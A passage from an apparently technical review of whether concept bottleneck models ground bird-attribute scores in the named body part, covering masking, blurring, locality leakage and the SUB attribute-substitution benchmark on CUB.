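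The peaks fall mainly on the head. The 0.80 for head concepts therefore doesn't show that the model reads those concepts properly, because a model that chose a patch on the head for every concept would also do well on them. A stricter test supports this. Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly, and checked whether each peak was closer to its own part than to the other. A model that always chose the head would get the throats right and the bellies wrong, and score 0.5. The class-level model scored 0.519. The image-level model scored 0.569, which is better but still not good.

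### Why the head?

Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to heads being especially useful for telling species apart. With class-level labels, any patch that identifies a goldfinch predicts "yellow breast" and all the goldfinch's other concepts. Many other birds also have a plain yellow breast, so a patch of it is much less distinctive than one with the bill, the eye and the edge of the black cap. Training rewards whichever patch best predicts the label, and nothing in the labels favours the breast.

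Image-level labels weaken this shortcut. Two goldfinches with identical faces can have different breast labels, so the predictor has to look at the breast to tell which label is right. The share of well-placed peaks was 4.4 times as high for head concepts as for body concepts in the class-level model, compared with 1.3 times as high in the image-level model.

The architecture was the same, so the change of labels must explain most of this difference. But the two training runs also treated hidden parts differently. When an annotator could not see a part, Saralajew and colleagues gave the image-level label only a tenth of the normal weight, while class-level labels always had full weight. If a leaf covers the goldfinch's breast, the class-level model still has to predict "yellow breast" from something visible, often the face. Part of the preference for heads may come from such photographs.

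The small patches may also contribute. A patch of plain yellow feathers shows the colour but often doesn't show whether the feathers are on the breast, the belly or the back, whereas a face is recognisable even at 33 pixels. Small patches would therefore favour the head with either kind of label.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary CBMs, which can combine evidence from the whole image and whose scores contain more information about the species (see a later section). Furby and colleagues noticed a strong response at the eyes in an ordinary CBM, which hints that heads matter there too, but this evidence comes from saliency maps.

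### Outside the part, but is it the species?

When the winning patch for "yellow breast" is on the face, the BagNet's score certainly depends on evidence outside the breast. Saliency maps of ordinary CBMs suggest the same, with less certainty. Neither result shows that the evidence works by identifying the species. A yellow face could predict a yellow breast because it identifies the species (class lookup) or because the two tend to occur together (correlated-part reading). Either would put the peak on the head, and either could produce a map that covers the whole bird. Switching to image-level labels doesn't separate them, because class-level labels strengthen both. Class-level labels make the species a perfect guide to the breast label, and they make the link between a yellow face and a yellow breast perfectly regular within each species.

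A whole-bird map also has a more innocent explanation. To tell that a striped area is a wing and not a breast, a network may need to see where the head and tail are, as a person would. Pixels all over the bird would then affect the "striped wing" score, even though the evidence for stripes came from the wing. The BagNet cannot use the head and tail this way, because none of its patches is large enough to show how the parts are arranged.

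Even in the BagNet, the peak shows only which patch scored highest. If a patch on the breast scored almost as high, covering the face would barely change the model's score, and the breast would matter more than the peak suggests. Testing this requires changing the photograph and measuring the effect on the score.

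## What happens to a concept score when its part is hidden?

One can test whether a concept score depends on a body part by hiding that part in the photograph and running the model again. If the model scores "black crown" from the crown, covering the crown should lower the score a lot, while covering the tail should hardly change it. The test requires no saliency method and works on any CBM, including those whose features draw on the whole image.

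### Hiding a part, with controls

The keypoints in CUB let a program run the test on thousands of photographs:

1. Choose a concept that names a part, such as "black crown", and record its score.
2. Cover the area around the part's keypoint with black, with an average colour or with blur.
3. Run the model again and record how much the score has changed.
4. Repeat the test with the cover over an unrelated part, or over a random place.

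Step 4 is necessary because any patch on a photograph disturbs a network to some extent. Suppose that covering the goldfinch's crown lowers its "black crown" score from 0.97 to 0.60, and covering its tail lowers the same score to 0.62 (invented figures). Hiding the crown then has almost no effect of its own, so the drop to 0.60 is not good evidence that the network reads the crown.

Under part reading, covering the crown should change the score a lot, and covering the tail should not change it. Under class lookup, covering either part should change the score only slightly, because a goldfinch is still easy to recognise with its crown or tail covered. Under correlated-part reading, the score should change most when the parts from which the model infers the crown are covered. The test can therefore show that a model does more than read the part. But if covering any part changes the score only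 slightly, the model might be looking up the species or combining many correlated parts.

### Black patches on birds

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues turn this test into two numbers. They define a concept's *local region* as the smallest set of pixels that settles whether the concept is present. For "red tail", that is the tail. *Relevant masking* is the average change in a concept's score when one blacks out its own region, and *irrelevant masking* is the average change when one blacks out the region of some other concept:

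$$R = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j} \big| g_j(x^{(j)}) - g_j(x) \big|, \qquad I = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j} \frac{1}{|S_j|} \sum_{j' \in S_j} \big| g_j(x^{(j')}) - g_j(x) \big|$$

Here $x^{(j)}$ is the photograph with the region of concept $j$ blacked out, and $S_j$ is the set of concepts whose region differs from that of $j$. $R$ and $I$ are also averaged over photographs. A model that predicts every concept from the part it describes should have a high $R$ and an $I$ near zero.

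For CUB, they blacked out all pixels within a distance of 30% of the image's width from the part's centre, except those closer to another part. They also tested photographs of everyday scenes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, and the mask covers the object's bounding box.

The tests covered a plain CBM, a CEM, a probabilistic CBM that represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors, and a label-free CBM that learns its concepts without human concept labels.

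| Images | Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, hiding the named part changes a score hardly more than hiding a different part. For the plain CBM, the changes are 0.113 and 0.107, which Raman and colleagues describe as a 4.7% difference. This is probably a relative difference, since the two figures are only 0.6 percentage points apart. The rounded figures give a little over 5%, and the unrounded ones could well give 4.7%.

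They also describe the effect of masking as a surprisingly small loss in accuracy, at most 15%. But $R$ measures the change in concept scores, not in accuracy, and it averages over all concepts, most of which are absent from any one bird. Suppose one concept in ten is present. If a model read each concept perfectly from its part, masking the relevant part would lower the present concept's score from about 1 to about 0 and leave the other nine near 0, for an average change of about 0.1. The plain CBM's change of 0.113 under relevant masking is therefore roughly what we would expect if it read concepts from their parts.

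Masking irrelevant parts changes concept scores by 0.107. This is the main problem for the view that the model reads each concept from its part, which predicts a change near zero. For the CEM, even masking the relevant part changes the scores too little to fit that view. If a tenth of the concepts are present and they account for all of the change, their scores fall by only about 0.35 each.

The plain CBM's results are just as uniform across individual body parts. Blacking out the belly changes the scores for belly concepts about as much as those for back and forehead concepts. The average change for the back is 0.10. The pattern is the same when the patch is the average colour of the training images instead of black.

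The COCO results are better, at least for the plain CBM, where hiding an object affects its concept score about one and a half times as much as hiding another object does. COCO's labels record which objects each photograph contains, so this fits the idea that class-level labels partly explain the weaker results on CUB. But the two tests differ in other ways. COCO's concepts are separate objects, such as a bowl and a spoon, while CUB's include neighbouring patches of feathers, such as the crown and nape. The bounding boxes used to hide COCO objects also cover them more completely than the clipped discs used to hide CUB parts.

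### Larger patches on tails

To check whether the patches were too small, Raman and colleagues used the tail, which usually stands apart from the rest of the bird. They blacked out everything within a given distance of the tail's centre, including pixels closer to other parts, and increased that distance from 1% to 30% of the image's width. At 30%, the disc can cover more than a quarter of a square image.

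Raman and colleagues looked only at predictions of tail colour and tail shape in which the model was at least 75% confident. If the model needed to see the tail, its confidence should have dropped towards 50% as the patch grew. Larger patches changed the scores more, but even the largest didn't change the confident predictions much, so the model must have been using something other than the tail. They think it infers the tail's colour from parts such as the chest, and suggest it may have learned to do this because some training photographs don't show the tail. A model that recognised the species would give the same result.

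### How much of the score survives?

Label-free CBMs are a useful comparison because they don't learn from CUB's attribute labels. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, had GPT-4o list concepts such as "black beak" and "striped black head". They then marked the parts in 300 CUB photographs. For each concept present in a photograph, they set every pixel in the box around its part to zero and compared the scores before and after.

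The standard label-free CBM kept 87% of its score when the part was hidden. It learns from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. VLG-CBM, which gets its training labels from an object detector that searches each image for the concepts, kept 90%. The locality-aware model of Jeon and colleagues, designed to predict each concept from the right region, kept 79%. The standard model's score fell by 0.11, from roughly 0.86 to 0.75, so on average it would still predict a black beak after the beak was hidden.

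Jeon and colleagues found the same result on photographs of skin disease, where the concepts describe the lesion. After the lesion was deleted, the standard model kept 81% of its score and VLG-CBM kept 89%.

This insensitivity can arise without class-level labels, because CLIP and the object detector evaluate each image separately. Species information could still contribute, because Jeon and colleagues built both older models on an image network that they had already trained to classify CUB's species. The features below the concept layer may therefore have separated the species before either model learned any concepts.

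Jeon and colleagues don't report a control in which they blacked out a different region, so we don't know how much of each drop in score came from hiding the part. The locality-aware model's score could have dropped more partly because that model is more sensitive to black boxes anywhere in the picture.

### Blurring the part

Saralajew and colleagues did include controls. For each concept that was present, they blurred the part it names and measured how far the concept's score fell. They then subtracted the fall caused by a random blur and, separately, the fall caused by blurring an unrelated part. They compared a CEM with their patch-limited model, in which each score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Both models had learned from class-level labels.

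| | Patch-limited model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score when its part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Excess over a random blur | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Excess over a blurred unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |

The patch-limited model's scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Within the CEM's column, blurring the crown lowers a crown score about as much as blurring something unrelated does. Saralajew and colleagues counted only concepts that were present, so absent concepts can't have diluted the average.

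The patch-limited model responds to the evidence, but much of that evidence is on the head. Blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.755 for concepts that name a part of the head, but by only 0.135 for all other concepts. Subtracting the excesses in the table from 0.437 gives a fall of about 0.08 for a random blur and about 0.28 for a blurred unrelated part. The larger fall for an unrelated part makes sense if that part is often the head.

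For the head concepts, the fall of 0.755 also shows that no patch elsewhere matched nearly as well as the one on the head, because such a patch would have kept the score up. For a concept like "yellow breast", the fall of 0.135 shows that the breast contributes something, but not much for the part that the concept names.

Blurring the named part also changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, even though the concept's score hardly moved. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that inspecting the scores wouldn't reveal why the prediction had changed. A CEM's label predictor also uses the vectors behind the scores, and the blur may have altered those. But one blur can also shift all 112 scores slightly, and many small shifts together can change the predicted species. Without knowing how often random blurs change the prediction, it is hard to say how many of the changes were related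 to the part.

### Changing everything except the part

The reverse test leaves the part alone and changes the rest of the picture. If the score depends only on the crown, nothing that happens elsewhere should affect it. Raman and colleagues made a deliberately severe version, in which an optimiser searches for the change that moves the score most. They call the result *locality leakage*:

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_j \ \max_{x'} \big| g_j(x') - g_j(x) \big|, \qquad x' = x \ \text{ inside the local region of } j$$

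The search uses projected gradient ascent, which computes how each pixel affects the score, adjusts the pixels slightly to shift the score, restores those inside the local region, and repeats. A value of 1 means the search could turn a confident "yes" into a confident "no", or the reverse, without changing the part.

Locality leakage is largely separate from leakage in the usual sense, which is class information in the scores. Raman and colleagues compared it with two existing measures of how much a concept's predictions reveal about other concepts. On simple drawings, those measures detected almost no unwanted information in any of the models, yet locality leakage differed widely between shallow and deep networks. Distant pixels can change a score even when it matches its concept perfectly and contains no other information.

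Each drawing has one to eight positions, with a square or a triangle at each, and the concepts record which shape is at which position. Raman and colleagues made the shapes independent, so the shape at one position doesn't help a model predict the shape at another. The class doesn't determine the concepts, so a model can't get them right from the class alone.

| Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking | Locality leakage |
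|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 | 1.000 |
| CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.724 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.635 |

The seven-layer CBM does about as well on the masking test as a model could. Each position has two concepts, "square" and "triangle", and exactly one of them is true. If a perfect model scored both as absent when the position was hidden, one of the two scores would change by 1, for an average change of 0.5. Hiding other positions changes the CBM's scores by only 0.052. Yet the optimiser can reverse any of the CBM's concept predictions by altering pixels outside that concept's position.

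These two results are compatible because masking measures the effect of one particular change, while locality leakage measures the effect of the worst change an optimiser can find, which may not resemble anything in the training images. The network learned from the training drawings to read the right position, but training on them did not penalise it for responding to strange pixel patterns elsewhere. Neural networks are generally vulnerable to such adversarial changes.

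The leakage fell when Raman and colleagues penalized large changes to the original drawing, but they could still find slightly altered drawings with a leakage near 1. The leakage was at least 0.4 for every CBM with three to seven layers, and tended to rise with depth. At seven layers, it stayed at 1.0 even when they held the number of parameters or the size of the receptive field constant.

So a concept score can depend on other regions even if the model has no class shortcut or correlated parts to exploit. High locality leakage on birds would therefore be no evidence that a model had learned the species. Raman and colleagues didn't measure locality leakage on CUB because the search it requires alters photographs too drastically.

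For real photographs, they proposed a milder measure, *locality intervention*. It compares a photograph with other real images that have the same value for one concept but different values for others, and takes the largest difference in that concept's score. When the training set contained half of the available concept combinations, the measure was 0.06 on the drawings and 0.14 on CUB. A low value suggests that the score is stable, but it doesn't rule out class lookup. A predictor that recognised every species and returned its row of concept labels would get a value of zero, because its score would never differ between two images with the same label.

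### What else could explain a small change?

A black patch can look like the feature it is meant to hide. If a goldfinch's crown is blacked out, a model that detects crown colour perfectly may still predict a black crown. On pale skin, a black rectangle may look like a dark lesion. The average-coloured patches on CUB avoid this problem for most concepts, and the results didn't change.

Hiding a part may also leave some of the evidence in place. The goldfinch's black cap extends from the crown to the forehead, so a mask that spares every pixel nearer to the forehead's keypoint leaves the cap's front edge visible. Even a complete mask can reveal something through its outline, since the gap left by a long forked tail shows roughly how long the tail was. Blur destroys stripes and spots but roughly preserves the average colour, so a blurred yellow breast is still yellow. This may partly explain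 why blurring had so little effect on the CEM, although it strongly affected the patch-limited model.

A more serious difficulty is that a patch makes the image unlike those the network was trained on. No bird in the training set has a black disc on its belly, and a network may react to the disc itself. This effect can be large. For the CEM in the table of drawings, hiding the wrong position changed the scores almost as much as hiding the right one (0.355 against 0.380), although the shapes are independent and the other positions therefore carry no information about the concept. If the similar values for the plain CBM on CUB (0.107 and 0.113) arose in the same way, they reflect the network's reaction to patches more than its use of the bird's parts. The CEM on CUB is less likely to have this problem, because its scores hardly changed with any patch.

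Another reason for small changes is that scores *saturate* near 0 and 1. A fall of 0.034 from 0.99 to 0.956 takes the odds from 99 to 1 down to about 22 to 1, while the same fall from 0.60 barely changes the odds. Many concept scores lie close to 0 or 1, so hiding a part might remove a good deal of evidence but barely change the score. Measuring the change before the network squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1 would avoid this.

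Saturation can explain why the CEM's changes are small, but it doesn't so easily explain why hiding the crown and hiding the tail change the "black crown" score equally. It compresses both effects in the same way, so if the crown supplied much more of the evidence than the tail, hiding it should still have lowered the score noticeably more.

Finally, class-level labels mark a part's concepts as present even in images where a leaf hides the part, so the model is trained to score them as present anyway. A mask hides the part much as a leaf does, so a score that stays steady under masking may not be a fault.

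### May a model infer what it cannot see?

An ornithologist who recognises a goldfinch can say what colour its legs are even when long grass hides them, and we wouldn't call her answer a mistake. One could argue that a concept predictor that does the same has learned something true about birds, and that a model that made no prediction whenever a part was hidden would be worse.

Raman and colleagues reject this defence because concept scores are used both to predict the species and to explain that prediction to a person. An inferred score may be accurate enough for the prediction, but it doesn't work as an explanation. If the model infers the leg colour from the species and then lists the leg colour among its reasons for naming the species, the explanation is circular.

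The explanation misleads even if the model infers the legs from the breast without identifying the bird. A user who sees high scores for the crown, breast, wing and legs will think that four observations support the prediction. If the model inferred all four scores from the face, only one observation supports it, and a misleading face would make all four scores wrong.

Corrections also depend on what is visible. Koh and colleagues, who simulated corrections, call it unrealistic to replace the value of a hidden part, since a person looking at the photograph couldn't know what to enter. By the same reasoning, a person can't check a score for hidden legs.

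Raman and colleagues still allow a predictor to use whatever is relevant to the concept, and for a concept that describes the whole image, every pixel is relevant. A predictor may presumably use the head to locate the wing, but it shouldn't infer the wing's colour from the head. They add that a predictor that relies only on the part should transfer better to other tasks, because the match between breast and leg colour in these 200 species may not hold for other birds.

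The reply succeeds if the scores are meant to explain a prediction, which is the usual reason for building a CBM. It is weaker if someone only wants to catalogue attributes, because then the ornithologist's method is better than leaving the entry for the legs blank.

Much of the dispute arises because one number is used for two statements, "this bird has pink legs" and "pink legs are visible here". CUB's annotators could mark a part as not visible, but a class-level label cannot record this. A model that reported visibility separately could infer the traits of hidden parts without misleading anyone.

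The defence applies only to hidden parts. An ornithologist who can clearly see a female goldfinch doesn't record a black cap because the field guide shows one on the male. Masking can't show whether a concept predictor would make this mistake, because it removes the part whose appearance might contradict the species. A model might score the crown from its appearance when it is visible and from the species only when it is hidden, and masking the crown would still barely change its score. Testing for the mistake requires leaving the part visible and changing how it looks.

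## What happens when the part is recoloured or replaced?

One can also leave the part visible but change its appearance so that it no longer fits the species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown instead of the usual blue one. A model that reads the crown should give this bird a high score for "yellow crown" and a low one for "blue crown". A model that infers the crown colour from the class should do the reverse, because the rest of the bird still identifies it as a Blue Jay.

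A model that infers crown colour from the species only when the crown is hidden would get the yellow crown right. Masking can't distinguish this model from one that always infers the colour from the species.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) makes a similar point about language models. If researchers delete a person's race from a question, the model may still infer it from the person's name. If they replace the race with a different one, the model may use that instead.

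Correlated-part reading would produce the same result as class lookup, though. The Blue Jay's back, wings and tail are still blue, so a model that infers the crown's colour from them would also report a blue crown, without identifying the species.

### Shapes and artificial birds

Earlier experiments used computer-generated images, which let researchers control which objects appear together. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, generated scenes containing two to four solid shapes and trained a network to report which of six shapes were present. In some training sets, two of the shapes tended to appear together. In the test images, they appeared independently.

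One pair was a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). When the two always appeared together in training, the network got the torus right in 99.5% of test images but the icosphere in only 43.1%. It had apparently learned to report an icosphere whenever it found a torus. With the full training set, this problem appeared only at correlations of about 0.9 or more, but with less data it appeared at lower correlations. For some pairs, such as the cube and the sphere, the network recognised neither shape reliably. An ordinary test set with the same correlations as the training set did not reveal the problem.

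These scenes have no classes, so the network can't have inferred the concepts from a class. Correlations between concepts were enough to make it fail on new combinations. Heidemann and colleagues also measured correlations in CUB, where "blue forehead" and "blue crown" are among the most strongly correlated pairs. A model could therefore keep predicting a blue crown on the edited Blue Jay because its forehead is still blue.

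In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth created artificial birds with interchangeable parts. The 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings make 2,592 combinations, and 50 of these, drawn at random, serve as the species. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is a familiar kind of image. Hesse and colleagues built the dataset to test explanation methods, not CBMs. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) used a FunnyBirds dataset with deliberately correlated concepts.

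FunnyBirds would suit a replacement test of CBMs very well. Each species has 21 variants that differ from it in one part, and on average fewer than one of these matches another species. One could train a CBM on the 50 species, render the variants with the same software, and check whether the concept score follows the new part. The variants would show unfamiliar combinations of parts in a familiar image style. Because the species are random combinations of parts, a bird's tail is also little help in predicting its beak except by narrowing down the species, which would make it easier to distinguish class lookup from reading correlated parts.

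### Generating birds with one changed attribute

Bader and colleagues generated 38,400 realistic images for their benchmark, SUB (Substitutions on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), because a CBM trained on CUB can't be expected to recognise the parts of a cartoon bird. SUB combines 33 CUB species with 32 new attributes, in 768 pairings with 50 images each.

Bader and colleagues use FLUX.1-dev, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. A prompt for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown often produces an ordinary Blue Jay, so they generate two images at once from the same noise. One prompt is for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, and the other is for any bird with a yellow crown, which is easier to generate. At each step, the method compares the noise it is about to remove from each image. Where the two predictions are similar, it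 uses their average in both images, and where they differ, each image keeps its own. The averaged area covers the whole image at first, then shrinks until the two images develop separately. The method discards the second image, which has by then helped to give the Blue Jay a yellow crown.

Changing a shape or a pattern requires a more specific guide. The second prompt names a Brown Thrasher for a spotted breast and a hummingbird for a needle-shaped bill.

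Several rounds of filtering followed:

1. Bader and colleagues generated 20 ordinary images of each CUB species and kept the 33 species that a separate bird classifier always recognised.
2. They kept 45 attributes that a model for answering questions about images could identify in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy.
3. For each of the 1,485 pairings of species and attribute, they generated 500 images. They discarded those in which the question-answering model did not find the new attribute, and kept the 50 in which it was most confident. Pairings with fewer than 50 usable images dropped out.
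4. Volunteers checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that were clearly present in fewer than 90% of them, and pairings in which too much else had changed.

The new attributes are easy to see in the remaining images. According to the volunteers' ratings, 98.9% of the labels are correct for the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112 CUB concepts.

The edits preserve species less reliably. Volunteers recognised the intended species more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, but more than 90% of the time for only 10. Bader and colleagues consider this acceptable because they mainly want known attributes in new combinations. It is a bigger problem when testing whether a model looks up concepts by class, since a model that mistakes an edited Blue Jay for another bird will look up that bird's attributes, which might include the new one. Four of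 the 32 attributes are primary colours of the whole bird, and making a Blue Jay mostly orange removes much of what identifies it.

### Two scores

Bader and colleagues tested CBMs on the 17 shared attributes and recorded two scores. $S^+$ is the share of images in which the model detects the new attribute, and $S^-$ is the share in which it does not report the old one. For the Blue Jay with a yellow crown, the model is correct on $S^+$ if it predicts "yellow crown" and on $S^-$ if it does not predict "blue crown".

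The table gives both scores in per cent, along with the share of CUB labels each model gets right. The column "new minus old" is the rate at which the model predicts the new attribute minus the rate at which it still predicts the old one, or $S^+ - (100 - S^-)$.

| Model | New detected ($S^+$) | Old dropped ($S^-$) | New minus old | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8 | 51.6 | −7.6 | 96.7 |
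| Joint CBM | 34.3 | 54.0 | −11.7 | 96.9 |
| CEM | 45.7 | 87.2 | 32.9 | 81.3 |
| Per-concept CBM | 0.39 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 79.4 |
| Independent CBM, image-level labels | 32.8 | 73.6 | 6.4 | 85.3 |
| Joint CBM, image-level labels | 27.1 | 67.1 | −5.8 | 86.0 |
| Human volunteers | 94.0 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 82.5 |

The independent CBM still reports the old attribute in 48.4% of cases, and the joint CBM in 46.0%. Both report the old attribute more often than the new one, even though only the new one is in the picture. People rarely make either mistake. Their task was a little easier, because they picked one attribute from a list, so choosing the new one automatically ruled out the old one. (The human figure for CUB is the agreement between single annotators and the majority vote.)

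The per-concept CBM, which uses a separate network for each concept, shows why both scores are necessary. It never reports the old attribute, so on $S^-$ alone it would beat the human volunteers. But it detects the new attribute in only about one image in 250. It seems to predict "absent" for nearly everything, and its 79.4% on CUB fits this. The chance levels that Bader and colleagues give imply that about four-fifths of the CUB labels are "absent", so a model that always predicted "absent" would get about 80% right. (The ratio of one to nine that Koh and colleagues report is presumably an average over concepts, which the rare ones pull up.)

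"New minus old" partly corrects for this bias. Predicting "absent" every time gives zero, and so does tossing a coin. A model that always read the part correctly would score 100, while one that always recognised the species and looked up its concepts would score −100. The independent and joint CBMs score close to the middle of this range.

The two scores don't show how often each combination of answers occurs. A CBM doesn't have to choose exactly one crown colour, so it can report the new colour, the old one, both or neither. If both scores cover the same images, the independent CBM reported the old attribute and missed the new one in between 8% and 48% of them, as a lookup would. Reporting both colours would suggest that the model mixes evidence from the crown with evidence from elsewhere, and reporting neither might only mean that it reports a colour only on strong evidence.

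### Is 41% worse than chance?

The independent CBM reports the new attribute on 40.8% of the edited birds, but it rarely reports absent attributes on ordinary photographs. On CUB test photographs, it gets 95.9% of the labels right for the attributes in SUB, so even if all its mistakes were false reports of an absent attribute, it would report an absent attribute only about 5% of the time. Bader and colleagues point out that every CBM they tested detects the new attribute less often than a coin toss would, but a coin toss would also report a yellow crown on half of all ordinary Blue Jays.

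So the edits probably changed the model's scores a great deal. If the model had recognised each species and returned its row, putting a yellow crown on a Blue Jay would not have changed the scores. Some of the 40.8% could come from birds that the model took for another species, but a pure lookup still doesn't easily explain the figure.

The CEM's 45.7% is less impressive by the same reasoning. It gets only 77.9% of the CUB labels right for these attributes, so it might predict absent attributes up to 28% of the time. Its advantage is more in no longer predicting the old attribute.

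### Did image-level labels help?

The conference abstract of *SUB* says that the common practice of training on class-level labels does not lead to generalised recognition of the concepts. Yet the models trained on image-level labels detect the new attribute even less often, though they are better at no longer reporting the old one. For the independent CBM, switching to image-level labels cut reports of the old attribute by almost half, from 48.4% to 26.4%, but cut reports of the new one by only a fifth. The larger fall for the old attribute is what one would expect if class-level labels tie the scores to the species. If the model had only become less likely to report any attribute, both rates might have fallen by similar proportions. For the joint CBM, they did (28% and 21%), so the evidence is mixed.

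Bader and colleagues also trained CBMs on soft labels, which record the annotators' confidence instead of a plain yes or no, but they describe one of these models inconsistently. In the text, they say the model with 11.2% on $S^+$ and 91.6% on $S^-$ was trained on class-level soft labels. In their table, they mark it as trained on image-level ones and give 12.9% and 94.0% for the class-level version. Either way, the soft-label models mostly predict "absent", and none of them detects the new attribute in more than 12.9% of images. The inconsistency shouldn't affect the independent and joint CBMs in the first two rows, because they match about 97% of the CUB labels, which would be very hard without training on class-level labels.

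### Models that never saw the CUB labels

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar vision-language models, which many newer CBMs depend on for their concepts. For each image, the model had to choose either the best description from a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none". Guessing would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time and avoid the old one 90.7% of the time. For the CBMs, guessing gives 50% on both, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

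The six models chose the new attribute in 39.2% to 46.8% of cases, far more often than chance. They chose the old one in 18.3% to 26.9% of cases, two to three times the chance rate. Human volunteers chose the new attribute 92.4% of the time in this version of the task.

A model that never trained on CUB's class-level labels can therefore still favour an attribute that is no longer in the picture. CLIP may have learned what Blue Jays usually look like, or it may be responding to the blue on the rest of the bird. It may also be poor at judging single parts. On ordinary CUB photographs, the six models match about 79% to 80% of the class-level labels, compared with 74.6% for guessing.

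### Do the models infer the concepts from the species?

Bader and colleagues call their results strong evidence that the models "infer concepts from the predicted class rather than grounding them in the image". If this means that the crown has no influence on the score, the rate at which the models detect the new attributes is evidence against it. The results fit better with a weaker claim, that the species has a large influence and often outweighs the visible part, but there are other explanations to rule out.

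One possible explanation is that the CBMs cope badly with generated images. Bader and colleagues didn't run them on unedited generated birds, so we don't know how often they would detect a generated Blue Jay's blue crown before it was changed. If they detected it 95% of the time, then changing the crown would have removed about half of those reports. If they detected it only 50% of the time, changing the crown would have made almost no difference, and the case for lookup would be much stronger. The separate classifier did recognise unedited generated birds of these 33 species, but it is a different network and was identifying species rather than crown colours.

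A bias towards "absent" explains the low detection of the new attribute, especially in the per-concept and soft-label models, but not why the independent and joint CBMs still predict the old attribute nearly half the time.

The models might also struggle simply because a combination is new. A network that learned "yellow crown" from birds with yellow faces may not recognise the same yellow above a blue face, even if it bases the score entirely on the head. Bader and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few combinations for a model to generalise. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives a related example with generated robots. For robots of types not in the training data, a CEM's vectors still contained the shape of the feet, but in a form that a model fitted to the familiar types could not decode. Failing on a new combination therefore doesn't prove that a network didn't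 use the part.

The model may be inferring the crown's colour from other parts of the bird that usually accompany it. This alternative is the hardest to exclude because it explains both why the model misses a yellow crown and why it still reports a blue one. SUB changes one attribute and tries to leave the others alone, so the features that normally accompany a blue crown are still in the image. A failure on these images shows that a concept's score depends on evidence outside the part, and that this evidence can outweigh what is visible in the part itself. It doesn't show that the model gets the crown colour by identifying the bird as a Blue Jay.

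It would be stronger evidence that a model had learned only the class if it returned the species' whole row of concept values for an edited image. Bader and colleagues show one such case, a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, for which the CBM predicted exactly the concept values of the Blue Jay class. They don't report how often this happened across the benchmark, and yellow crowns aren't among the benchmark's 32 new attributes. An approximate match would mean little, since even a model that read every part perfectly would return a row that differed from the Blue Jay's in only two places, the old crown colour and the new one. Frequent exact matches would be informative, especially since the rounded scores of the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained differed from the nearest species' row in about four places even on ordinary photographs.

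It would also help to know which species the models predicted for the edited birds. If the models kept predicting the old attribute mainly when they still predicted the original species, that would support class lookup, though correlated parts could produce some of the same pattern.

### Recolouring real photographs

A simple version of the test avoids generated birds altogether. It starts from CUB photographs that the model already handles correctly:

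1. Choose photographs of Blue Jays in which the crown is clearly visible. CUB's certainty ratings help to find them, because the lowest rating means that the annotator could not observe the attribute.
2. Outline the crown. CUB's keypoint gives only its position, so a person or a segmentation program has to draw the edge.
3. Change the colour inside the outline to yellow, keeping the light and shade of the feathers.
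4. Record the scores for "blue crown" and "yellow crown" before and after.
5. Undo the edit, make the same colour change to an equally large area of the back, and record the same two crown scores.

The edit to the back is the control. It introduces as much strange yellow into the photograph as the edit to the crown does, so any difference between their effects must come from where the yellow is. Let $z_j(x)$ be the score for concept $j$ before the network squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, which avoids the problem of saturated scores. The preference for yellow over blue is then

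$$m(x) = z_{\text{yellow crown}}(x) - z_{\text{blue crown}}(x)$$

and the effect of the crown itself is $m(x^{\text{crown}}) - m(x^{\text{back}})$, where the superscript names the recoloured part.

Suppose the model's preference for yellow over blue is −6 in the original photograph, −5 with a yellow back and −1 with a yellow crown (invented figures). Recolouring the crown raises the preference by 5 points, 4 more than recolouring the back. The model still favours blue because evidence from the rest of the bird outweighs the crown. A yes-or-no score would mark this answer wrong and miss the crown's effect.

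Even a pure lookup may respond to the edit, because the crown helps to identify the species. If a yellow crown lowers the probability of a Blue Jay from 0.98 to 0.70, and the rest goes to species without blue crowns, a lookup's "blue crown" score also falls to about 0.70. So does its score for every other concept that the Blue Jay has and those species lack. In a model that reads the parts, only the crown scores should change. One should therefore record all 112 scores, not just the two for the crown.

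The edit may leave a rim of blue around the yellow, or the new colour may look painted on. Repainting the crown in its original blue with the same tools shows how much the editing alone affects the scores. A black or white crown has no hue to change, so a goldfinch's black cap needs a change of brightness as well. The crown must also still be recognisable as a crown. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), which tests programs that outline objects in images, likewise requires its edits to change the attribute but keep the target region identifiable.

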